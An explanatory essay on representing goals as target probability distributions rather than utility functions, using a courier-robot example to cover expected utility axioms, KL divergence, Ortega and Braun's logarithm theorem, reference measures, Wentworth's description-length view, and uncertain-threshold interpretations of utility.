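# Representing goals as probability distributions over future observations, compared with utility functions

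## Two ways to write down a goal

Decision theorists and economists usually write a goal as a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. Some control engineers, neuroscientists and AI researchers instead write it as a probability distribution, which gives every outcome the probability it would have if things went as wanted. Both attach numbers to outcomes. If an agent replaced its utility function with a suitable distribution, would it still make the same choices, and would any information about the goal be lost?

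A courier robot has one parcel to deliver. An outcome is one complete way things could turn out, described in as much detail as the problem needs. Three outcomes are enough here: the parcel arrives on time, arrives late, or is lost. The robot's owner can state the goal as utilities of 1, 0.36 and 0 for these outcomes, in that order, or as a target distribution $p$ of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The robot can take the main road or a shortcut through a rough neighbourhood, and for each route it has a predicted distribution $q$ over the three outcomes.

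| Outcome | Utility | Target $p$ | $q$, main road | $q$, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Late | 0.36 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Lost | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The last three columns each add up to one, but the utilities don't have to. The two ways of stating the goal are still related, because taking the logarithm of each target probability, then shifting and rescaling the results, gives the utilities to two decimal places.

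### Expected utility

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes that an action would bring about, so each route is a lottery. The usual way to score one is by its expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(q) = \sum_x q(x)\,u(x)$$

For the main road this is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.36 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.708, and for the shortcut it is 0.65 + 0.018 = 0.668. The robot is slightly more likely to be on time if it takes the shortcut, but it loses three times as many parcels that way, so it should take the main road.

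John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard argument in 1944 for maximising average utility, rather than utility in the worst case or the most likely case. They started from an agent's preferences between lotteries, without assigning numerical values to outcomes, and asked what those preferences must be like for the agent to count as maximising the expected value of something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out their four axioms.

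Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. This is a stronger requirement than it looks, since people often have no settled view on how to compare very different things. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, in which someone with circular preferences pays a little for each trade around the circle and ends up with what they started with and less money.

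Continuity requires that, for any outcome ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good. This implies that a small enough risk of death is worth taking for ten dollars. Many people feel that no such risk could be, but they will cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar note. Continuity also lets us assign numbers to outcomes. If "lost" has utility 0 and "on time" has utility 1, the utility of "late" is the chance of punctual delivery, with loss as the only alternative, that the owner considers just as good as certain lateness. Here that chance is 0.36. An owner who answered 0.9 would hardly mind lateness, because only a gamble that nearly always succeeds would be as good.

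The fourth axiom, independence, will cause the most trouble. If you prefer one lottery to another, you still prefer it after both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Suppose the depot tosses a coin each morning. On heads, a slow van takes the parcel and certainly delivers it late. On tails, the robot takes it by its chosen route. The coin and the van are the same for either route, so they should not affect the choice between routes. Expected utility satisfies this axiom. With the coin toss included, the main road scores 0.534 and the shortcut 0.514, so the main road still ranks first. The gap has halved because the choice of route now matters only half the time. People do violate the axiom in practice, most famously in a pair of choices that Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. One of the two decision rules defined below also violates it.

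Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function. The agent need not store this function. Their lotteries have known probabilities, like those of a roulette wheel, whereas a courier has to rely on its own forecasts. In 1954, Leonard Savage removed the need for known probabilities with a longer list of axioms, from which he derived both a probability function for the agent's beliefs and a utility function for its desires.

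These theorems don't determine a unique set of utilities. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves every preference unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of multiplying by 4 and adding 1. For the courier, that gives utilities of 5, 2.44 and 1, and the two routes now score 3.832 and 3.672, in the same order as before. It is therefore meaningless to say that punctual delivery is "2.8 times as good" as lateness, because on the new scale the ratio is about 2. Ratios of differences don't change, so the step from late to on time is 1.78 times the step from lost to late on either scale.

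Unlike utilities, the probabilities in a target distribution cannot all be doubled or increased by five, because they must add up to one. With three outcomes, that leaves two free numbers. A utility function over the same outcomes has only one meaningful number once the best and worst values are fixed, which is where lateness falls between them. The target therefore contains one more number than the utilities and is not just a rewriting of them. The extra number records how sharply the target concentrates on the better outcomes, and whether it affects behaviour depends on how the agent uses the target.

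### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

To use a target, an agent must be able to compare it with a forecast. The standard tools for this come from information theory, and all of them start from a measure of surprise, which is minus the logarithm of the probability an outcome had before it happened. With natural logarithms, the surprise is 2.303 for an outcome that had probability 0.1 and zero for one that was certain.

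Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution judged by its own probabilities, and so a measure of how spread out it is:

$$H(q) = -\sum_x q(x)\log q(x)$$

The main road's entropy is 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.898. A route with only one possible result would have an entropy of zero, and a route with three equally likely results would have 1.099, the maximum for three results.

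Cross-entropy keeps the forecast as the source of the outcomes but takes the surprise from the target:

$$H(q,p) = -\sum_x q(x)\log p(x)$$

An observer who mistook the owner's target for a forecast would expect deliveries to follow it. Cross-entropy is that observer's average surprise at what happens on the main road, which is 0.6 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.927.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, averages the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

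$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

For the main road, the "on time" term is about −0.092, which is negative because the forecast probability is below the target. The "late" term is 0.122, and the "lost" term is zero because the forecast and target agree. The total is 0.029. Single terms can be negative, but the total never is, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The order of the distributions matters, so the divergence is not an ordinary distance. Averaging over the target instead of the forecast, with the ratio inverted, gives 0.027. The difference is tiny here but can be very large in other cases. If the owner had given "lost" a target probability of zero, the divergence of any route with some chance of loss would be infinite, while the divergence in the other direction could still be finite.

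One identity ties the three quantities together:

$$H(q,p) = H(q) + D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

On the main road, 0.927 = 0.898 + 0.029. Writing $-\log p$ as $-\log q + \log(q/p)$ and averaging both sides under $q$ proves the identity. The entropy is the surprise the mistaken observer would still have with a perfect forecast of the route, because deliveries on it are uncertain. The KL divergence is the extra surprise from expecting the target instead.

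### Two rules for acting on a target

The standard rule for using a utility function is to maximise its expected value. Target distributions have no single standard rule, and researchers have proposed at least two. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) present both in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*. They call the target a "desire distribution" and add it from outside, because Bayesian inference only turns a model and some data into updated beliefs and does not include a goal.

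Under the log-score rule, which they call the evidence objective, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected log target probability:

$$\text{choose the action that maximises } \sum_x q(x)\log p(x)$$

The matching rule, their divergence objective, has the agent choose the action whose predicted distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the target:

$$\text{choose the action that minimises } D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

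The quantity in the log-score rule is negative cross-entropy, so by the identity above the two rules differ only by the entropy of the forecast. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) gives the same decomposition, calls the cross-entropy "energy", and attributes the difference between divergence and expected utility to the entropy term.

That one term changes what the numbers in the target mean. Suppose the owner writes 0.7 for punctual delivery. This could be a weight, meaning that punctuality counts for more than lateness and the ratio of 0.7 to 0.2 sets how much more. The owner would then be very happy if every delivery arrived on time, and the log-score rule fits that goal. But 0.7 could also be a proportion, meaning that the owner wants about 70 deliveries in 100 to arrive on time. That would be a strange goal for a courier, but wanting outcomes in set proportions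 is normal for a music player on shuffle or a machine meant to roll fair dice, and there the matching rule is the natural choice. The list (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) doesn't show which meaning the owner intended, so we can't tell whether a target distribution expresses the same goal as a utility function until someone specifies the rule that goes with it.

Much of the confusion on this point arises because the idea developed in several fields for different purposes. In decision analysis, Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, showed that the expected utility of a lottery can be read as the probability that it does at least as well as a second, independent lottery. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, extended the result to Savage's axioms and credited Karl Borch with a closely related approach in 1968. Their "target"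 is an uncertain threshold for success, and its distribution describes where the threshold might lie, not how often each outcome should occur. Control engineers intended the matching rule from the start. Miroslav Kárný proposed in 1996 to choose the controller that brings the joint behaviour of controller and machine as close as possible to an ideal distribution, and Kárný and Guy (2006), in *Fully probabilistic control design*, extended the method to machines whose internal state the controller cannot observe. Kungurtsev and Russo (2026), in *Towards Tsallis Fully Probabilistic Design*, who use the letters $p$ and $q$ the other way round, replace the KL divergence with a broader family of divergences. In neuroscience, active inference is a theory in which agents perceive and act by a single principle of inference. These agents represent their goals as distributions over observations, or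 over states of the world where they can observe those states fully. According to *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), the designer generally has to specify the distribution in advance, because the agents usually cannot learn suitable preferences themselves. The idea has since reached agent foundations, the part of AI safety research that studies what it means for a system to have goals, where Richard Ngo's essay *On Goal-Models* recasts a goal as a model of how an agent wants the world to be.

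## Translating a utility function into a target distribution

Under the log-score rule, a target distribution and a utility function can always express the same goal if the list of outcomes is finite. The translation takes one line in each direction, but it needs some inputs that a utility function doesn't supply, and most disputes about the translation concern those inputs.

### The exponential and the logarithm

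To turn utilities into probabilities, raise $e$ to the power of each utility, which makes every number positive, and divide by the total so that the results add up to one:

$$p(x)=\frac{e^{b\,u(x)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x e^{b\,u(x)}$$

Here $b$ can be any positive number. Taking logarithms gives $\log p(x) = b\,u(x) - \log Z$, and averaging both sides under an action's predicted distribution $q$ gives

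$$\sum_x q(x)\log p(x) \;=\; b\,EU(q)-\log Z$$

The left side is what the log-score rule maximises. The right side is expected utility multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by a second constant, and both constants are the same for every action. The log-score rule and expected utility therefore rank actions identically for any positive $b$. This is why Millidge and colleagues could say that their evidence objectives correspond to maximising reward or utility.

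Conversely, a target distribution $p$ that gives every outcome nonzero probability defines a utility function $u(x)=\log p(x)$. An action's expected utility is then its log score by definition.

For the courier, $b = \log 7 \approx 1.946$ turns the utilities of 1, 0.36 and 0 into the owner's target of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Other values of $b$ give other targets:

| $b$ | On time | Late | Lost | Log score, main road | Log score, shortcut |
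|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.26 | −0.99 | −1.01 |
| 1.946 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.93 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | −1.51 | −1.71 |

An owner who wrote down the first target would seem not to mind losing parcels much, and an owner who wrote down the last would seem very strict. But a robot that follows the log-score rule takes the main road for both owners, and would make the same choice for both between any other pair of routes. At $b=0$ the target would be uniform and every route would score the same, so $b$ must be above zero.

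A target contains this extra number $b$, which a utility function lacks. Its inverse, $1/b$, is the temperature, and designers of active inference agents set it by hand. In *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (2026), simulated agents decide how much to invest with various partners. Their preferences over payoffs come from this formula, with the payoff divided by a temperature, and they have no direct preference about whether a partner cooperates or defects. Payoffs range from 5 to 12.5, so the target makes the best payoff about 1,800 times as probable as the worst at a temperature of 1, but only about 4.5 times as probable at a temperature of 5.

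Those agents don't follow the plain log-score rule, so the temperature can affect what they do. There is some experimental evidence that sharpness matters for them. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* compares "hard" targets, which put nearly all the probability on one state, with "soft" ones that spread it out. The agents had to cross a three-by-three grid from corner to corner, and they scored plans partly by divergence from the target. When they also had a target for each intermediate step, all ten hard-goal agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards, while soft-goal agents still failed occasionally. Without intermediate targets, the soft-goal agents did slightly better (15% against 14.2%). The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of temperature, however, because the two groups also differed in what they preferred. The soft targets graded squares by their distance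 from the goal, whereas the hard ones treated all the wrong squares as about equally bad.

The logarithm of a probability also has an older use, as a score for forecasters. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) combines the two uses under the name "epistemic utility". A hungry agent might assign a higher probability to outcomes in which it gets food, and so reveal its goal through its beliefs, but the same formula also rewards an agent for predicting accurately. The two uses differ in which distribution the agent can change. A forecaster can't change how often events happen, so it adjusts $p$ and scores best when $p$ equals the true frequencies. A courier adjusts $q$ instead, because its target is fixed. With full control over outcomes, it would score best by making the target's most probable outcome certain.

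### Zero means infinitely bad

The exponential of a finite utility is never zero, so this translation never gives an outcome zero probability, though people who write targets directly can easily do so. If the owner gives "lost" a probability of zero, the logarithm of that probability is minus infinity, and so is the score of any route on which loss is possible. A route that loses one parcel in a million then scores the same as a route that loses a third of them, and both score worse than a route that always delivers late.

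A target distribution that gives an outcome zero probability violates the continuity axiom, under which some small enough risk of the worst outcome is always acceptable. Some people want to violate the axiom. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a moral prohibition on killing an innocent person that outranks every other consideration. Very many acts carry a tiny chance of killing someone, so the prohibition gives strange advice under risk, and defenders of such rules still need to explain how to rank risky acts. A zero in a target distribution raises the same problem.

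Designers usually keep the logarithm finite by writing a number close to zero instead of zero, as the designers of the hard-goal grid agents did. The number they choose affects the relative utilities of the other outcomes. Suppose the owner writes 0.7 for punctual delivery, about 0.3 for lateness and 0.0001 for loss. If utilities are scaled so that loss is 0 and punctual delivery is 1, lateness has a utility of 0.90. Writing 0.00000001 for loss raises that to 0.95. The number therefore also determines how much risk of loss the robot should accept to avoid a delay, even if the designer chose it only to keep the logarithm finite.

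### Ortega and Braun's theorem

Nothing so far shows that the exponential translation is the only one that works. An owner could also use the target probabilities themselves as utilities, setting $u = p$. On a scale from 0 for loss to 1 for punctual delivery, lateness would then have a utility of 0.17, instead of 0.36 under $u=\log p$. The robot would therefore choose a 25% chance of punctual delivery (with loss otherwise) over certain lateness, whereas under $u=\log p$ it would refuse. Under either utility function the robot maximises expected utility, so its preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

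Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, gave an argument for the logarithm. They started from a system whose behaviour has known probabilities and proposed to read those probabilities as signs of purpose, so that a more probable event counts as a more desirable one. The fuller statement is in Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*. They write $U(A\mid B)$ for the utility of event $A$ given that $B$ holds, and require three things of it:

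1. It is a real number.
2. It is additive, up to a constant $\beta$: $U(A\cap B\mid C)=U(A\mid C)+U(B\mid A\cap C)-\beta$.
3. It is monotonic: $U(A\mid B)>U(C\mid D)$ exactly when $P(A\mid B)>P(C\mid D)$.

Their illustration of additivity is breakfast. The utility of drinking coffee and eating a croissant should equal the utility of the coffee plus the utility of the croissant given the coffee, minus the constant. The theorem is that if one function $f$ converts probabilities into utilities in every probability space, and the results meet these requirements, then

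$$f(P)=\alpha\log P+\beta,\qquad \alpha>0$$

To prove this, we first subtract the constant by defining $g(p)=f(p)-\beta$. If each of $n$ successive events has probability $p$ given that the earlier ones happened, they all happen with probability $p^n$. By additivity, their joint utility is $n$ times the utility of one of them, so $g(p^n)=n\,g(p)$. Setting $p=1$ gives $g(1)=0$, so by monotonicity $g$ is negative for every probability below one.

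Now compare two probabilities $p$ and $q$ (here just two numbers between zero and one). For any $n$ there is a whole number $m$ such that $p^n$ falls between neighbouring powers of $q$:

$$q^{m+1}<p^n\le q^m$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $n\log q$, which is negative and so reverses the inequalities, gives

$$\frac{m}{n}\le\frac{\log p}{\log q}<\frac{m+1}{n}$$

Applying $g$ instead of the logarithm gives the same bounds for $g(p)/g(q)$, because $g$ also preserves order and turns powers into multiples. The two ratios therefore lie in the same interval of width $1/n$. With $p=0.2$, $q=0.7$ and $n=10$, $m$ is 45, so both ratios lie between 4.5 and 4.6. With $n=100$, both lie between 4.51 and 4.52. Since $n$ can be as large as we like, the ratios must be equal, so $g$ is a multiple of the logarithm. The multiple is positive because more probable events have higher utility.

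The proof is sound, so any doubts must be about its requirements, and additivity is the most doubtful of these. Some obvious counterexamples to it fail. Additivity allows a second coffee to be worth less than the first, as it usually is, because Ortega and Braun point out that the second coffee's utility is conditional on having had the first. It also allows for a pair of shoes sent in two parcels, because the right shoe can have high utility if the left one has arrived and none if it hasn't.

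Details that nobody cares about cause more trouble. Suppose that, under the target, it rains on half of the days when the parcel arrives on time. By additivity, "on time in the rain" and "on time in dry weather" each have the utility of "on time" plus $\log 0.5$ (taking $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$), which is 0.69 lower. An owner who didn't care about the weather would give all three the same utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow this, because they constrain preferences between lotteries and don't require an event's utility to fall whenever it is described in more detail.

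Additivity is much more natural for costs of information, since a longer description takes more bits. Ortega and Braun's later work moved in that direction. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) restated the requirements in terms of gains in utility, which removed the constant, and added a version with a negative $\alpha$ for an opponent who makes good outcomes less likely. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) applied the same three requirements to the cost of changing a system's state of information, which is higher for less probable changes. Utility entered separately, as a gain that could take any values.

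### The list of outcomes matters

The weather example points to a practical problem with writing a target first and deriving utilities from it. Suppose $u=\log p$, where $p$ is the owner's target, and the robot must choose between a delivery that is certain to be late and a gamble with equal chances of punctual delivery and loss. The gamble scores 0.5 × (−0.357) + 0.5 × (−2.303) = −1.33 and the late delivery scores −1.61, so the robot gambles.

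Now suppose someone splits "on time" into two outcomes, according to whether the recipient signs with a blue pen or a black one. Nobody cares which pen is used, and the two are equally likely in both the forecast and the target, so each new outcome has a target probability of 0.35. The logarithm of 0.35 is −1.05, which lowers the gamble's score to −1.68, so the robot reverses its preference and chooses certain lateness.

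The exponential translation from utilities avoids this problem. Both pens keep a utility of 1, and with $b=\log 7$ the weights become 7, 7, 2 and 1. The total target probability of punctual delivery rises from 0.7 to 0.82, but the robot's choices stay the same. The problem comes from keeping the old probabilities when the list of outcomes changes, because whether a target probability of 0.7 is high or low depends on the probability the list would give that outcome anyway.

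The repair is to state the comparison. A reference measure $m$ assigns each outcome a baseline weight, and utility is the logarithm of the target relative to that baseline:

$$u(x)=\log\frac{p(x)}{m(x)},\qquad p(x)=\frac{m(x)\,e^{b\,u(x)}}{Z}$$

If each of the three original outcomes has a baseline probability of 1/3, punctual delivery has a ratio of 0.7 to 1/3, or 2.1, and a utility of 0.74. Late delivery has a utility of −0.51, and loss has a utility of −1.20. The gamble has an expected utility of −0.23, which is higher than that of late delivery. Splitting "on time" into two outcomes by pen halves both the baseline and the target probability, so each new outcome still has a ratio of 2.1 and the gamble's expected utility is still −0.23.

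The plain logarithm is the special case in which every item on the list has the same baseline. With four items at 1/4 each, "on time" has a total baseline of 1/2, so its target probability of 0.7 is much smaller relative to its baseline, and lateness gets the higher utility. Mathematically, neither baseline is the correct one, so two people can agree on every number in a target and still have different utility functions because they disagree about $m$.

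When outcomes form a continuum, they can't be counted individually, so some baseline is unavoidable. A target for arrival times is a density, such as a probability per minute. Switching to hours multiplies every density by 60, which adds the same constant to every logarithm and changes no choices. But describing the trip by its average speed instead of the time it took changes the density by a different factor at each point, so the logarithm of the density gives different utilities for the same deliveries.

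One natural choice for $m$ is the distribution over what would happen by default. In Ortega and Braun's 2012 version, a decision-maker starts with an initial distribution $p_0$ and, when faced with gains $U$, changes it to one proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}$. Here $\beta$ measures resources and takes the place of $b$. This is the repaired formula with $p_0$ as the reference measure. The decision-maker stays near the default when $\beta$ is close to zero and settles on the best outcome as $\beta$ grows without limit.

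### Why the logarithm cannot value events

So far utilities have belonged to complete outcomes. Ortega and Braun's requirements also cover events, which can contain several outcomes, and there the plain logarithm gives absurd results. "On time" has a target probability of 0.7 and a logarithm of −0.36, while "on time or lost" has a target probability of 0.8 and a logarithm of −0.22. Adding the worst outcome has raised the event's score. Adding any new outcome with positive probability does the same, because it makes the event more probable. The event that contains every outcome therefore scores highest, with a probability of one and a score of zero. The 2009 paper states this upper limit as a basic property of its rewards.

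The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a version of decision theory in which events and propositions have desirabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes its distinctive axiom, Averaging. If two propositions can't both be true, the desirability of "one or the other" must lie between their separate desirabilities. Jeffrey calculated it as an average weighted by the agent's beliefs, and the result doesn't depend on how finely one divides the proposition. If the robot takes the main road, "on time" has a probability of 0.6 and a desirability of 1 on the owner's original scale, while "lost" has a probability of 0.1 and a desirability of 0. The desirability of "on time or lost" is therefore 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86.

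A reference measure partly fixes this problem. With equal baselines of 1/3, "on time or lost" has a ratio of 0.8 to 2/3, which is 1.2, and its logarithm of 0.18 lies between 0.74 and −1.20. It is still not the ordinary average of those two utilities, which is −0.23. The formula averages the exponentials of the utilities and then takes the logarithm, which gives good outcomes more weight. Ortega and Braun use the same kind of average as the value of an uncertain situation. In their formula it approaches the ordinary expected gain as $\beta$ approaches zero, and the largest possible gain as $\beta$ becomes very large, as if the agent could rely on getting the best outcome. The logarithm causes no problem for valuing complete outcomes if the baseline is fixed, but an agent still needs its forecasts to value events.

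### Goals as codes

John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2021) interpreted the translation in terms of data compression in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*. An efficient code gives shorter strings to more common messages, as Morse code does with one dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". The best code for a distribution $p$ uses $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits for outcome $x$. These lengths needn't be whole numbers, because a code can encode many outcomes together and spread the rounding over all of them.

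Wentworth proposes choosing a code suited to the world as one wants it to be, rather than as it is. In a code built for a world with a house in it, a finished house has a short description and a pile of lumber has a long one, so building the house shortens the description. On this view, optimising means acting to reduce the expected number of bits needed to describe the world while the code stays fixed.

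In the code based on the owner's target, a report of a punctual delivery takes 0.51 bits, a late one 2.32 and a lost one 3.32. Reports from the main road take 1.34 bits on average and reports from the shortcut take 1.45, so the main road is better. These averages are the cross-entropies in bits, and minimising them is the log-score rule. The exponential translation makes this equivalent to maximising expected utility, and Wentworth notes that the translation gives a family of codes for each utility function, one for each scale. In the comments, mattmacdermott pointed out that the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who developed active inference, often builds targets in the same way. AlexMennen distinguished the construction from the Jeffrey–Bolker transformation, which starts from an agent's beliefs, whereas this one does not use them.

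Cross-entropy is the sum of entropy and KL divergence, so Wentworth could split any problem of maximising expected utility into two parts: making the outcome more predictable, and bringing its distribution closer to the target. These parts can conflict. Guaranteeing punctual delivery would give the robot zero entropy and a divergence of 0.357, while reproducing the target exactly would give it zero divergence and an entropy of 0.802. Since the guarantee has the lower total, a utility maximiser with full control would move away from the target to remove the uncertainty. One commenter concluded that only the entropy term matters in such cases. Wentworth replied that the divergence still determines which outcome the agent makes certain.

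If no action can change the entropy, actions affect only the divergence, and maximising utility is the same as matching the target. Wentworth mentions thermodynamics as a setting where entropy can't be reduced. In other settings, actions do change it (the main road's forecast has an entropy of 0.898 and the shortcut's has 0.791). *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* handles these cases by redescribing the situation so that the entropy is fixed. In its example, an agent determines a result by either flipping a coin or rolling a die. In the new description, both always happen and the outcome includes both. The agent only chooses which one to copy into the result, so the total entropy is the same either way.

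Edouard Harris wrote out a formal version in the comments, and Wentworth confirmed it. Harris's version adds an extra variable that is independent of the original outcome, leaves the original outcome's probabilities unchanged, and makes the target uniform over the extra variable. The expected description length then rises by the same constant for every action. For the total entropy to stay fixed, the extra variable must also be noisier whenever the original outcome is less noisy, by exactly enough to compensate.

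For the courier, a coin toss can serve this purpose. If the robot takes the shortcut, it also tosses a fair coin, with an entropy of 0.693. If it takes the main road, it tosses a biased coin that lands heads about 27% of the time, with an entropy of 0.586. Both routes now have a total entropy of 1.484. Including the coin raises the main road's divergence from the target from 0.029 to 0.136 and leaves the shortcut's at 0.212. The difference between the divergences, 0.076, now equals the difference between the two log scores.

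The trick is valid, but it proves less than the phrase "make the world look like the target" suggests, because the designer has to invent a variable that nobody cares about and tune its noise separately for each action. A robot that matched the target on the original three outcomes alone would be following a different rule.

The commenter localdeity objected to the idea that optimising means compressing. Suppose that 100 bits describe the state of the world, and that someone hates a quarter of the possible states, scattered at random, and likes all the others equally. Specifying one of the liked states still takes 99.58 bits. Giving this person everything they want therefore shortens the description by less than half a bit, so the amount of compression is a poor measure of how much anyone gains.

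Wentworth regarded this as an advantage, because a large target is easy to hit and satisfying such a person requires little sacrifice from other people. Wentworth also argued that utilities have no absolute size, so there is no fact about whether the gain was large. localdeity answered that relative sizes are enough to make the point. If half of the liked states are worth 1 and the other half 2, the hated states could be worth 0, −100, or something far worse. Each of these values gives different preferences, but the sets of liked and hated states stay the same size.

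The objection is correct about the number of states, but Wentworth's formal statement is about expected code length, and there the objection fails. Expected length falls in proportion to the rise in expected utility. In the first example, going from a random state to a liked one raises expected utility by 0.25, which saves 0.36 bits if $b$ is 1 and 3.6 bits if $b$ is 10. The code does record how bad the hated states are, by giving them longer descriptions. But since the scale is arbitrary, a saving of 3.6 bits means nothing by itself, and the image of squeezing the world into a small region can mislead.

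localdeity also argued that shrinkage doesn't measure effort. Typing 100 chosen digits picks one possibility out of $10^{100}$ and takes a minute, while becoming a trillionaire picks one out of only $10^{12}$. Or take ten heavy rocks and a wall with ten rows of ten cubbyholes. Filling the top row and filling the bottom row are equally specific goals, but one takes far more lifting. Wentworth replied that lifting matters because energy is limited and has other uses, so a description of the whole world would include what the energy could have achieved elsewhere. localdeity's answer was that the same energy could turn one huge stone die or a thousand small ones, with enormously different amounts of shrinkage. Wentworth's reply explains why effort has a cost, but it does so by adding a resource constraint to the problem, and the code length alone contains no such constraint.

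### Outcomes without end

So far we have assumed a finite list of outcomes. With infinitely many outcomes, the total $Z$ may be infinite, and then dividing by it does not give a probability distribution.

Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in the same comment thread that someone who wants as many paperclips as possible has no best outcome, since there could always be one more. But a description can't be shorter than zero bits, so any code seems to imply a best outcome. Another commenter, Sonata Green, made the conflict precise for codes with whole-number lengths. Each number of items would need a longer code than the next number, and the lengths can't keep getting shorter forever.

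Rohin Shah's intuition was that a world with room for more paperclips is bigger and takes more bits to describe before anyone has optimised it, so there is more room for improvement. In Wentworth's mathematical account, very negative utilities cause no trouble because their exponentials are close to zero. If each lost parcel lowers utility by one unit and $b=\log 2$, the target probabilities of losing none, one, two and so on are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to one. If utilities rise forever, the exponentials add up to infinity. The same happens if utilities stay level, because giving every number of paperclips the same utility means adding the same positive weight infinitely many times.

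Wentworth's solution is to leave the distribution unnormalised, which statisticians call an improper distribution. Count paperclips only up to some limit $N$, and the code length for $X$ paperclips is

$$\log Z_N - bX$$

As $N$ grows, the first term goes to infinity, but it is the same for every $X$. Each outcome needs infinitely many bits, yet one more paperclip always saves the same finite number. Subtracting the infinite term leaves the comparisons between outcomes unchanged. Wentworth notes that information theory treats continuous quantities the same way, since an exact real number also takes infinitely many bits. The standard treatment separates out a term $\log dx$ for the precision of the measurement and measures everything relative to it.

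The subtraction makes the log-score rule usable again, but it recovers only the utility function. An outcome's score is now $bX$, the number of paperclips times a constant. Outcomes no longer have target probabilities, and nobody could draw samples from the target or check whether the world matches it.

In their 2009 paper, Ortega and Braun state the translation for any countable set of outcomes whose utilities have an upper limit, and for every positive scale. The level utilities above show that an upper limit isn't enough, because the sum of the weights must also converge. Whether it converges can depend on the scale. Suppose a parcel is $n$ days late, where $n$ is any positive whole number, and its utility is $-\log n$. At scale $b$ the weights are $n^{-b}$, and their sum is finite only if $b$ is greater than 1. The preferences are the same for $b=0.5$ and $b=2$, but only $b=2$ gives a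 target distribution. A reference measure can also make the sum finite. If the baseline weight halves with each extra day, the sum converges for every $b$, and for any utilities with an upper limit.

Unbounded utility is also a problem for ordinary expected utility. In *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) considered an agent that gives every computable environment a nonzero probability, with a computable lower limit on each. If the agent's utility function is unbounded in a way that a program can exploit, there are infinitely many environments whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink. Each adds at least one unit to the expected utility, so the sum doesn't converge. This happens for every policy the agent could follow, so expected utility can't rank the policies even before anyone turns the utilities into a target distribution.

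## Utility as the chance of meeting an uncertain threshold

Decision analysts have a way to turn a utility function into a probability distribution without the exponential. It needs no temperature or reference measure, and the distribution describes how good an outcome has to be to count as a success.

If only punctual delivery counts as success, the courier robot should take the shortcut, where it is on time with probability 0.65, compared with 0.6 on the main road. If any delivery counts, it should take the main road, which delivers 90% of parcels, compared with 70% for the shortcut. But the robot's owner may not know which standard the recipient will apply. If the strict standard has a probability of 0.64 and the lenient one 0.36, the main road succeeds with probability 0.64 × 0.6 + 0.36 × 0.9 = 0.708, and the shortcut with probability 0.64 × 0.65 + 0.36 × 0.7 = 0.668. These probabilities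 equal the expected utilities the routes had when on-time delivery, late delivery and non-delivery were worth 1, 0.36 and 0.

Castagnoli and Li Calzi describe this uncertain threshold, as do Bordley and LiCalzi. We can build one for any agent that has bounded utilities and obeys the axioms of expected utility.

### Building the threshold

The axioms supply a utility function $U$, but leave its zero point and its unit open. If the utilities are bounded, we can settle both by giving the worst outcome 0 and the best outcome 1. Now list the outcomes from worst to best. Along the list, $U$ climbs from 0 to 1 and never falls. A cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a random quantity is no higher than a given value, behaves in the same way. (If outcomes form a continuum, $U$ must also be free of certain jumps, and the continuity axiom takes care of that.) So there is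 a random threshold $T$ for which

$$U(x)=P(T\le x)$$

where $T\le x$ means that the threshold is no better than $x$, so that $x$ meets it.

The threshold must also be independent of what happens to the parcel. Bordley and LiCalzi ensure this by generating it from a random number between 0 and 1 that has no connection with the events the agent is uncertain about. For the courier, we could spin a wheel marked from 0 to 1, and set the threshold at "late" if it stops at 0.36 or below and at "on time" otherwise. The wheel knows nothing about traffic, so a late parcel meets the threshold with probability 0.36 whichever route the robot took. We can therefore multiply the two probabilities. Writing $X$ for the outcome of an action with predicted distribution $q$,

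$$P(X\ge T)=\sum_x q(x)\,P(T\le x)=\sum_x q(x)\,U(x)=EU(q)$$

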